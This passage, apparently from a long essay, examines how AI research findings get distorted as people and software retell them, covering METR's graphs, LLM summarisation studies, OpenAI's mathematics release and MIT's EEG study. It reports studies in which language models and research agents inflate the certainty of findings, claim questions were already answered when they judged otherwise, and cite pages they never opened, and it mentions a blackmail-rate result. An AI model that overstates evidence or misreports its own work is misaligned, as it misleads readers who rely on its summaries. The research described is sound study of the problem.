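All six cases involve dropped scope conditions. Several changes can also combine in one claim. Anyone who wrote in November 2026 that 95% of AI pilots fail used the wrong denominator, cited an old result, and left out a confidence interval that rested on two or three companies.

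None of the seven consistently makes AI look better or worse. Leaving out that the task was a toy server made Copilot look better, while leaving out that the 16 developers knew their code well made AI tools look worse. Presenting a test as a real incident can frighten people, but much the same change can flatter the models, as when a headline turns results on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks into a claim that AI can finish a week of human work.

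Readers can notice some of the changes without opening the paper, such as when a story gives no date or range. But nobody could tell from "95% of pilots fail" that the denominator was wrong.

### Interest, attention or misunderstanding

If interest drives the changes, errors should mostly favour whoever makes them, and many do. GitHub's "up to 55% faster" helped GitHub, and Altman's figure of a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water per query helped OpenAI. But some errors hurt the case of whoever made them. *The Autonomous Frontier* understated growth, and Masley once quoted a water figure that was too high.

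Having a stake in a finding seems to explain who repeats a distorted figure better than it explains who first distorts it. Vendors began using the 95% figure after Fortune's newsletter had made it famous, and NYPAN reposted the bottle-per-email story beside a request for donations. GitHub is an exception because it removed the conditions from its own researchers' result.

Competition for attention would produce striking claims in either direction, mostly in headlines and opening lines. Windows Central, Tom's Hardware and Fortune all ran headlines or web addresses that went further than the text below them, or picked the most dramatic end of a range. Fortune also reported a 96% blackmail rate in June 2025 and a 95% failure rate two months later. A publication with a fixed stake in how AI looks would be unlikely to promote both, but both make good headlines. A UMass Amherst summary of research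 on AI and journalism uses the term "attentional hype" for coverage that makes something seem especially important. Against this explanation, the Cardiff group found evidence that exaggeration brings press releases little or no extra coverage. Headline writers may believe that exaggeration works even if it doesn't, and it may affect readers' clicks differently from editors' choices of story.

If errors come from plain misunderstanding, they should appear where the source is unclear, and people with opposed interests should make the same ones. Anthropic's opening chart probably misled both a Fortune reporter and a defender of the blackmail study, and METR's minus signs seem to have misled academics reviewing the field. Readers can also interpret clear sentences differently. *Generics* are statements about a whole category without a number, such as "AI slows programmers". According to *Generics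 in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and two leading AI models interpret such statements differently, so scientists may encourage overgeneralisation without noticing. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), which studied how messages change as people summarise them along a chain, notes that word of mouth distorts information "even given best intents".

To help separate these explanations, researchers could draw a sample of retellings without knowing which contain errors, then count how many errors favour the people who made them. If misunderstanding were the only cause and errors were equally likely to go either way, about half would favour those people. Among 20 errors, 15 or more would do so by chance only about 2% of the time.

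Even a lopsided count would not show that the errors were deliberate, because people with a stake may sincerely misread a paper in their own favour. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give writers the same paper, pay a random half to promote one conclusion, and give a random half of each group a version that states every denominator and condition plainly. If the plain version removed most errors among both paid and unpaid writers, misreading would be the main cause. If errors persisted only among the paid writers, that would point to interest. To test the effect of competing for attention, the researchers could tell some writers that their headlines would compete for clicks, then check whether the headlines changed more than the articles.

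How people respond to corrections is weaker evidence. Hao published a recalculation, as one would expect after an honest misunderstanding. Windows Central left its headline unchanged, which looks more like competition for attention, though newsrooms also neglect old headlines.

### Summaries written by software

A chatbot has no clients, voters or subscribers of its own, so if its summaries change findings in the same ways people's do, those changes don't require a human motive.

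The best-known study on this question, which Times Higher Education covered in 2025, is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 of full medical articles.

They scored texts by their wording, counting a text as "generalised" if its results included a generic claim, a claim in the present tense or a recommendation. A summary overgeneralised if it made such a claim and the original did not. For example, an abstract that says coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats describes the people in one trial, but ChatGPT's summary that coffee "does not significantly increase" them is a present-tense claim about everyone.

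The table shows how many texts made generalised claims when models summarised 100 medical abstracts. One set of prompts simply asked for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

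Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee compared, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised claim by 1.9 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request backfired in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%.

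The study is also an example of how easily research findings can be overstated. Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency to generalise was 39 times as strong in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts, but that figure is an odds ratio. By their own counts, 89 of 100 summaries made generalised claims, compared with 20 of 100 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, a notice for journalists, says that the researchers analysed 4,900 summaries of abstracts and found them five times more likely to overgeneralise than human experts. The comparison with human experts used only the 600 summaries of full articles, which came from three models, and the "five times" is also an odds ratio (4.85). Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that the models produce "inaccurate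 conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the rate for LLaMA 3.3 under the accuracy prompt, and the researchers measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the method treats an abstract's cautious wording as the limit of what a summary may say, though scientists routinely go further in their discussion sections. This is a fair criticism of the word "overgeneralisation", since some of the broader claims were surely reasonable. Thelwall's results suggest the opposite for most sciences, where the abstract is already the bolder text. But Grawitch may still be right about the social sciences, the fields where, according to the article, discussions go furthest.

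#### Newer models

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the pattern did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this was an informal test on one paper. The problem still appears in larger tests of newer models, though less uniformly.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them as news, then had another model judge whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgements were closer to the average of 129 human judges than a typical single judge's were. In the news versions, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, raising it in 15% of cases and lowering it in about 31%.

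By the same measure, news stories that people wrote about these findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. The comparison is rough because the journalists weren't doing quite the same task, but they did better than the software despite having motives that software lacks. Instructions to keep the meaning, the evidence and the degree of certainty lowered the software's average for news rewriting from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases more balanced. A specific request therefore seems to work better than a general request for accuracy.

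Errors can accumulate when a model repeatedly rewrites its own text. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then paraphrase its own paraphrases. After one round, 20% of the sentences were more certain than the originals, and after five rounds 40% were.

*Research agents* search the web and write long reports with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven such systems. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the documents the report cited, and another collected evidence against it. A third model then judged whether the conclusion was stronger than the evidence allowed. On each of four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions were materially too strong. The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to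 93% for Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two most careful systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gives the most useful evidence on the cause. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, so the questions were very likely open before those papers appeared. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and otherwise mostly described earlier work as having already covered much of the question. Across the six leading systems, 34 of the 43 claims that an earlier paper nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. Among 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed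 more from their judgements.

Misunderstanding the source can't be the main cause here, since the same models answered narrow questions correctly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, also found good results on narrow questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers to set questions, though their true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. Smaller models made a few errors. Distortion seems to start when a model has to turn what it has read into flowing prose.

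A model's writing habits come from people, however. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the confident style of science journalism from their training text. Like Peters and Chin-Yee, they also suspect that later training contributes, because human raters may reward answers that sound decisive. They found no meaningful link between whether a model believed a claim and whether it strengthened it, which rules out one other explanation. If these suspicions are right, human interests and the competition for attention shaped the models before anyone asked for a summary. Models are then an imperfect comparison for isolating the effect of misunderstanding, though they do show that "may" can become "is" without anyone intending it.

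#### Finding the wrong source

Chatbots that answer questions about the news have a different weakness. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best four scored over 90%. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none, and a chatbot that had the right article almost always extracted the right answer. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% scored 19% to 70%.

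The AI news site AInauten published a retelling whose writer apparently never saw the source. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* has the same title as MIT Technology Review's article on METR's graph, but it describes a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve and doesn't mention how long tasks take. It looks like the work of software that had the headline and some general knowledge of METR, but not the article.

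### Whether the news hypes AI

Research on ordinary coverage gives a more mixed picture than the six cases, which might lead a reader to conclude that journalists exaggerate whatever they hear about AI.

The older studies found that the industry set the agenda. The Reuters Institute at Oxford examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and that the coverage often amplified companies' claims. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites similar findings from Canada and a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations". Nielsen directed the institute at the time, and so was partly vouching for its research.

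Accounts of the Reuters Institute's best-known percentage also differ on the denominator. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* says that 33% of *articles* were based on industry sources, while Nielsen says that 33% of the *sources* came from industry. Nielsen's version is probably right, because the institute's factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate*, also counts sources when it says that industry supplied more of them than any other group.

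*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found little hype in 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, dated July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor talk of disappointment, though disappointment was more common than grand promises. Only five mentioned massive job losses. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't include the coverage in which all six distorted claims spread.

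Their results agree with the older work on who gets quoted, since 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company. Tone varied greatly with the choice of sources. When the only people quoted had a stake in the AI product, 71% of articles were mainly positive (37 of 52), compared with 12% when nobody quoted had such a stake (5 of 41). This fits the idea that interested sources shape the news, but the topic may explain much of the gap. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker, and one covering a dispute over surveillance will call politicians and activists. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested people were still mainly negative, because the reporters added criticism of their own.

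The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a Manchester and Groningen study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The study covers June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the arrival of ChatGPT. The coverage was more critical than the researchers' field had assumed, but it presented AI's advance as unavoidable. João Magalhães, one of the two researchers, argues that this served the interests of big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance". His views on how newspapers should cover AI may have influenced his account of their coverage.

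More recent work does not settle the question. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, reports a "cautionary bias" in North American news. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a journal special issue, argues that hype is built into journalism's norms and narratives.

All of these studies examine tone, topics, storylines or the choice of sources, whereas the Cardiff group compared each story with the research behind it. A story's tone doesn't determine its accuracy. Sceptics misreported a finding when they repeated that 95% of pilots fail, and an enthusiastic newspaper can quote every confidence interval correctly.

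## How laboratories can publish so that fewer people misread them

Laboratories write the title, abstract and opening chart that most retellings start from, though they can't choose who retells their findings. In five of the six cases, the researchers' loose wording contributed to the distortion. METR has explained in more detail than most how it tries to avoid this.

### METR's choice of headline

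In August 2025 METR published a post about how it had announced its coding trial, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI. METR expected people to stretch the result into a claim that AI tools are useless. Many of its researchers instead believed that AI was already impressive and improving fast, and worried that humanity was unprepared for it.

METR considered two ways to present the main result. "AI slows down developers" described what it had measured, but the confidence interval reached almost to zero, and METR suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. "Developers overestimate speedup" had stronger statistical support, because the developers' forecasts lay far outside the interval, and METR thought it more likely to hold in other settings. It would also have been easier to reconcile with METR's graph of AI's rapid progress.

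METR chose the slowdown for its headline because its researchers were confident in the measurement and thought that "overestimate" alone understated it. A developer who expects to save 24% of the time and saves 10% has also overestimated the benefit, so readers of a headline about overestimation could have assumed that AI had helped.

According to the post, researchers who try to prevent misreading by stressing what they consider the right lesson are relying on their own view of the world, which may be wrong. If METR overrates AI, playing down the slowdown would pass that mistake on to its readers. If METR published only the data and left the interpretation to others, it would keep its own opinions out, but people in a hurry would make predictable errors. METR found no rule that settles this tradeoff in every case.

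A vendor who leaves out an awkward result and a researcher who plays one down to prevent misunderstanding can produce the same text. One check is whether the researchers would be as careful with a result they liked. METR's record is awkward on this point, because its graph of AI progress fitted its staff's worries and METR stated the graph's limits less prominently than the coding trial's. METR says it learned from the reaction to the graph, which is plausible, since the graph came first.

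Readers had taken the graph to cover all tasks, but METR meant only software tasks that a program can score. METR wrote that it had discussed the limits at length in the paper but wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. Marcus had also noticed that the paper made no claim about tasks in general, although the social media posts about it did.

Transformer would have gone further and led with a graph of the messier half of METR's tasks, which are more like real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at them. That graph would have stopped people from overrating the models of the day, but it would also have steered readers towards Transformer's view. Success on messy tasks was rising about as fast as on tidy ones, and a reader who saw only the low scores could have missed the growth.

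For the coding trial, METR expected many people to see only a shared image of the main chart. It rejected a neutral title because viewers would invent their own conclusion. It started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added conditions to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of developers and tasks. It also tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper, because otherwise someone who knows less about the study will write the short version.

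Some of the conditions reached the public. Fortune reported that there were 16 engineers, and Sina dropped "experienced" from its headline but kept it in the description underneath. Nobody has counted how often news coverage included each condition, and we don't know what would have happened with a shorter title.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company published the manuscripts fifteen days later, on 6 October. Until then, outsiders had the count but few of the proofs. Reporters were in a similar position with the 95% figure, when Project NANDA's website offered a request form instead of the report.

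The advisory group AGMAI, made up of nine mathematicians, surveyed the field about the September announcement and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it advised laboratories to publish the prompts, state which proofs a computer had checked, record later changes, report how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve, and not use results as marketing. According to AGMAI, its members take no payment and chose to form an independent group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. They do have a stake in the outcome, because they want companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use and to fund the work of understanding the results, though they would let existing non-profits allocate the money.

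OpenAI followed much of this advice. The release described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* included an estimate of the computing used, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and the number of problems attempted. AGMAI had recommended an online repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI kept the manuscripts in its own. It also gave the prompts for only ten proofs.

#### The denominator

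OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them (9%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. All three percentages are accurate, and so is the count of 722 manuscripts, but readers could easily mistake that count for the number of solved problems.

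Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate that OpenAI had announced earlier, but the two rates may refer to different sets of problems. If a laboratory always gives the denominator beside the percentage, readers can see whether two of its figures are comparable. The 9% rate estimates how likely the model is to solve the next problem someone gives it, and does not diminish the 234 solutions. At least one news site, TechSpot, included the denominator of 4,000 in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

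#### What "checked in Lean" covers

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The computer is meant to accept a proof only if it establishes the theorem as stated in the Lean file, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a mismatch between a theorem and its Lean version. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A short Lean version that looks right is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. For advanced theorems, the definitions behind a statement can run to thousands of lines.

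About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and reports that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. If each of the remaining 252 theorems belongs to a separate manuscript, a computer has checked the main result of about 35% of the manuscripts, so the headline "45% of the papers verified by computer" would be an exaggeration. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. For many of these papers, nobody has yet systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written code, though the post gives no reason to expect any of them to fail. Intermediaries can also make the English description of a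 checked statement less accurate.

#### Withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean's value because there was only one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would have affected that group more often than not. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust it. Fourteen other manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

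OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public history file, so anyone who had cited one of the papers could find out what had happened to it. Its staff had handled an earlier mistake worse. In October 2025, one of its vice presidents posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found existing solutions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that staff deleted or revised their posts. Deleting a post does not correct people who have already repeated it. The history file also followed public criticism. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) describes how mathematicians had accused OpenAI in August 2026 of falling short of academic standards in another release.

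A dated correction helps people who look for it, but Windows Central did not change its headline after Microsoft published a follow-up note on its list of forty jobs, and people misread METR's 2026 update on the coding trial in both directions.

### Ranges and open data

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 with a range from under two hours to over 20. Cotra kept the range when reporting on a later model, but *The Autonomous Frontier* dropped it. A laboratory could make the range harder to drop by giving it first ("somewhere between 2 and 20 hours") and the central estimate second. METR came close to this in June 2026, when it declined to call any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

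Publishing data helps outsiders find errors, but there is little evidence that it prevents them. Outsiders used METR's published data to find a weak assumption and confirm that the doubling time was robust, whereas Project NANDA's critics could not trace the "zero return" claim without its interview answers. These checks mostly reach specialists after the headline has spread. They can also give people more figures to choose from. TFD's reanalysis of the coding data, for example, produced three more.

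### The words that MIT researchers asked journalists to avoid

In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues released a preprint called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Fifty-four adults, 18 to a group, wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google search or with no tools while EEG caps recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity, a measure of how much brain regions work together, and was worst at quoting its own essays. After three sessions, 18 participants switched groups and wrote a fourth essay.

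Chow (2025) opened a TIME article by asking whether ChatGPT harms critical thinking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that headlines about AI making people stupid and lazy had gone viral. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answered "No!" to a question about whether chatbots make people "dumber" and listed words for journalists to avoid. Willison (2025) quoted the list on 21 June, when it included "stupid", "brain rot" and "harm". The researchers later added others, such as "passivity", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that people had used chatbots to summarise the paper.

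Three days after Willison's post, an article titled *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) appeared. The next day *Nature* published a careful account, which Scientific American reprinted as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* The writer gave the number of participants in the last session, quoted outside experts, and reported Kosmyna's warning that the study could not show whether habitual use changes how people think. The writer had spoken to Kosmyna and might have been just as careful without the list.

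The page also conflicted with the study's own publicity. Kosmyna and Hauptmann asked reporters not to write "impact negatively", but the abstract, on MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* page, refers to "potential cognitive costs" and says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed". Kosmyna told TIME that a "GPT kindergarten" would be "absolutely bad and detrimental", although nobody in the study was under 18. The Media Lab then celebrated the attention in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which describes the study as research on the "cognitive costs" of chatbots.

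A list of banned words could not have fixed the flaws in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* itself. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants, and found that two parts of the paper reported the same fourth-session result in opposite directions. They also objected that the original researchers tended to stress findings that fitted their hypotheses, and argued that less connectivity need not mean less engagement. Kosmyna told *Nature* that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, so "underperformed" is a poor word for lower connectivity.

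*Ten simple rules for socially responsible science*, by Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues (2023), warns that a separate statement of limits may not be enough, because the public often relies on the title, abstract or press release. It recommends putting context into the main account, though this advice is based on examples rather than a trial. In one example, researchers retracted a study of police shootings in the United States after criticism, citing as a reason its continued use to argue that policing has no racial bias. Researchers who withdraw papers because of the conclusions people draw from them face the danger that METR described.

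The question-and-answer page also states that the study had no funding. A declaration like this takes one line. *The GenAI Divide* did not include one, so reporters had to discover for themselves that its authors were working on AI agents. But a declaration mostly helps readers decide how hard to check a claim, and it does not keep the claim accurate when someone repeats it.

Plain wording might reduce misreading. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers on language technology to explain what they mean by words such as "predict" and "reason", which outsiders associate with thinking, and to use plainer words where they exist. The paper includes no experiment. It also says Kosmyna's study claims that AI-assisted writing reduces critical thinking, although the participants took no test of critical thinking, so even an expert on the subject can repeat the press's version.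 METR's phrase "speedup of -18%" is a stronger argument for plain wording, because it seems to have misled academics about whether AI had helped.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Good wording does not help when a company decides what to publish about its own models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for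 a delay.

It matters most that the company cannot veto publication. An outside group with the right to publish creates a source document that the company might never have written. Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Readers of that report know where the gaps are, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A delay could do as much damage as a redaction if the company's own account reaches journalists weeks earlier.

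Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators work inside the company by agreement and depend on its goodwill to stay. That gives them a reason to keep good relations with the company, though nothing published so far suggests that this has softened their findings. In its 2025 post, METR described being able to publish without concern for intellectual property as a benefit of being an independent non-profit. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory give up part of that freedom but get much better evidence.

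### Whether caveats survive

METR's Thomas Kwa told MIT Technology Review that the "hype machine" would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. He had good grounds. Three months after he published his list of misreadings, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described optimists, people worried about catastrophe and chief executives all drawing unsupported conclusions from the graph. The article also explained what the graph doesn't measure, so the journalist knew its limits, even if the people described did not.

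In the press-release trial, only 20% of stories repeated a release's statement about cause, which supports Kwa's point about how much gets lost. But almost no stories included such a statement when the release did not, and the weaker randomised comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

Kwa is right that most retellings will lose a caveat, but the evidence suggests that including one still makes a difference. A caveat can even reach a headline. OpenAI warned in its notes on its mathematics release that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors, and Chen (2026) put the warning in the title of *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The trial also found no sign that careful wording reduces coverage much, so a laboratory has little to lose by using it.

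Kwa's objection applies more strongly to AI than to medicine in one respect. A health story usually starts from a press release, so the reporter at least sees the caveat before leaving it out. METR's graph is shared as an image, and most people who share it have never seen the caveats. A caveat can reach them only if it is in the image itself.

Writers are also more likely to keep a limit that is part of the claim. They can drop a separate caveat by deleting a sentence, but removing "experienced" or "may" changes the finding, which more people will hesitate to do. In the same trial, 67% of stories matched the evidence when the release's main claim did, compared with 39% when it did not. The 67% is far higher than the 20% for separate statements, though the two measures are not strictly comparable and both come from the non-randomised analysis.

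### The choices graded by evidence

All the trials of press releases and abstracts concern medicine. Only the test of human-like wording used texts about AI.

| Choice | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the strength of the main claim to the evidence | Tested in trials | A small gain in news headlines (56% against 52%); readers of an abstract without spin rated a treatment's benefit 0.7 points lower out of 10 |
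| State what the study cannot show | Tested in trials | News stories carried the statement in 15% of cases against 10%, which could be chance; larger effects on readers when researchers also removed spin |
| Replace human-like words for AI | Tested in a trial | Little or no effect on readers' views |
| Publish the full report with the headline | Cases only | The 95% figure and OpenAI's September announcement spread before outsiders could easily check them |
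| Name the denominator | Cases only | TechSpot passed on OpenAI's 4,000; the 95% figure shows the cost of leaving it out |
| Give the range with the main number | Cases only | One writer kept METR's range and another dropped it |
| Put the conditions in a chart's title | Cases only | Some retellings of METR's coding trial kept them |
| List words to avoid | Cases only | Headlines used them anyway |
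| Publish a follow-up note or dated correction | Cases only | Useful to people who look; old headlines stay up |
| Publish data or computer-checkable proofs | Cases only | Outsiders found errors and confirmed results |
| Write an accurate summary at every length | Untested | METR's reasoning |
| Define technical words | Untested | Wilson's advice |
| Declare interests | Untested | No trial of its effect on retellings |
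| Give outside evaluators the right to publish | Untested | The arrangements date from late 2026 |

A low grade means that nobody has measured the effect, and several of the untested choices are sensible and take little effort. Stating the denominator would probably help more than anything else in the table, because readers cannot work it out from the percentage and journalists seldom have time to look for it. Researchers could easily test this by giving journalists two versions of the same AI press release, one with the denominator in the headline number and one with it further down, and counting the errors in their stories.

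### An abstract sentence and a figure title, rewritten

The abstract of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* includes this sentence: "Over four months, LLM users consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels." A more careful version might be:

> Eighteen adults who wrote three 20-minute essays with ChatGPT were less able to quote their own essays than 18 who wrote without tools, and had less connectivity between brain regions on most EEG measures. The study cannot show whether regular use of ChatGPT changes how people think or learn.

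The new version names the people, the task and the comparison, and replaces "underperformed" with what the researchers measured. The linguistic results would need another sentence. The new version is more than three times as long as the original, so a press officer will shorten it unless the researchers do so first. They could offer, "In a study of 54 adults, those who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at quoting them afterwards." This shorter version leaves out the brain recordings that made the study famous, on the judgement that the quoting result is easier to interpret. The researchers might reasonably disagree.

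For the time-horizon graph, an obvious title would be "The length of tasks AI can do is doubling every seven months". It invites most of the misreadings on Kwa's list. For the original 2025 data, METR could have written:

The length of software tasks that AI completes with 50% success doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval: 5.5 to 8 months). Length is the time skilled people take to do a task, not the time the AI runs. The estimate is based on 170 tasks that a program can score.

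"Software" limits the claim to one field, and the dates would show anyone who finds the image in 2027 that it is old. "With 50% success" is longer than "half the time", but a hurried reader could take the shorter phrase to mean that the AI works twice as fast as a person. A designer will want to shorten the 19-word title, but the 50% should be the last thing cut, because the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.
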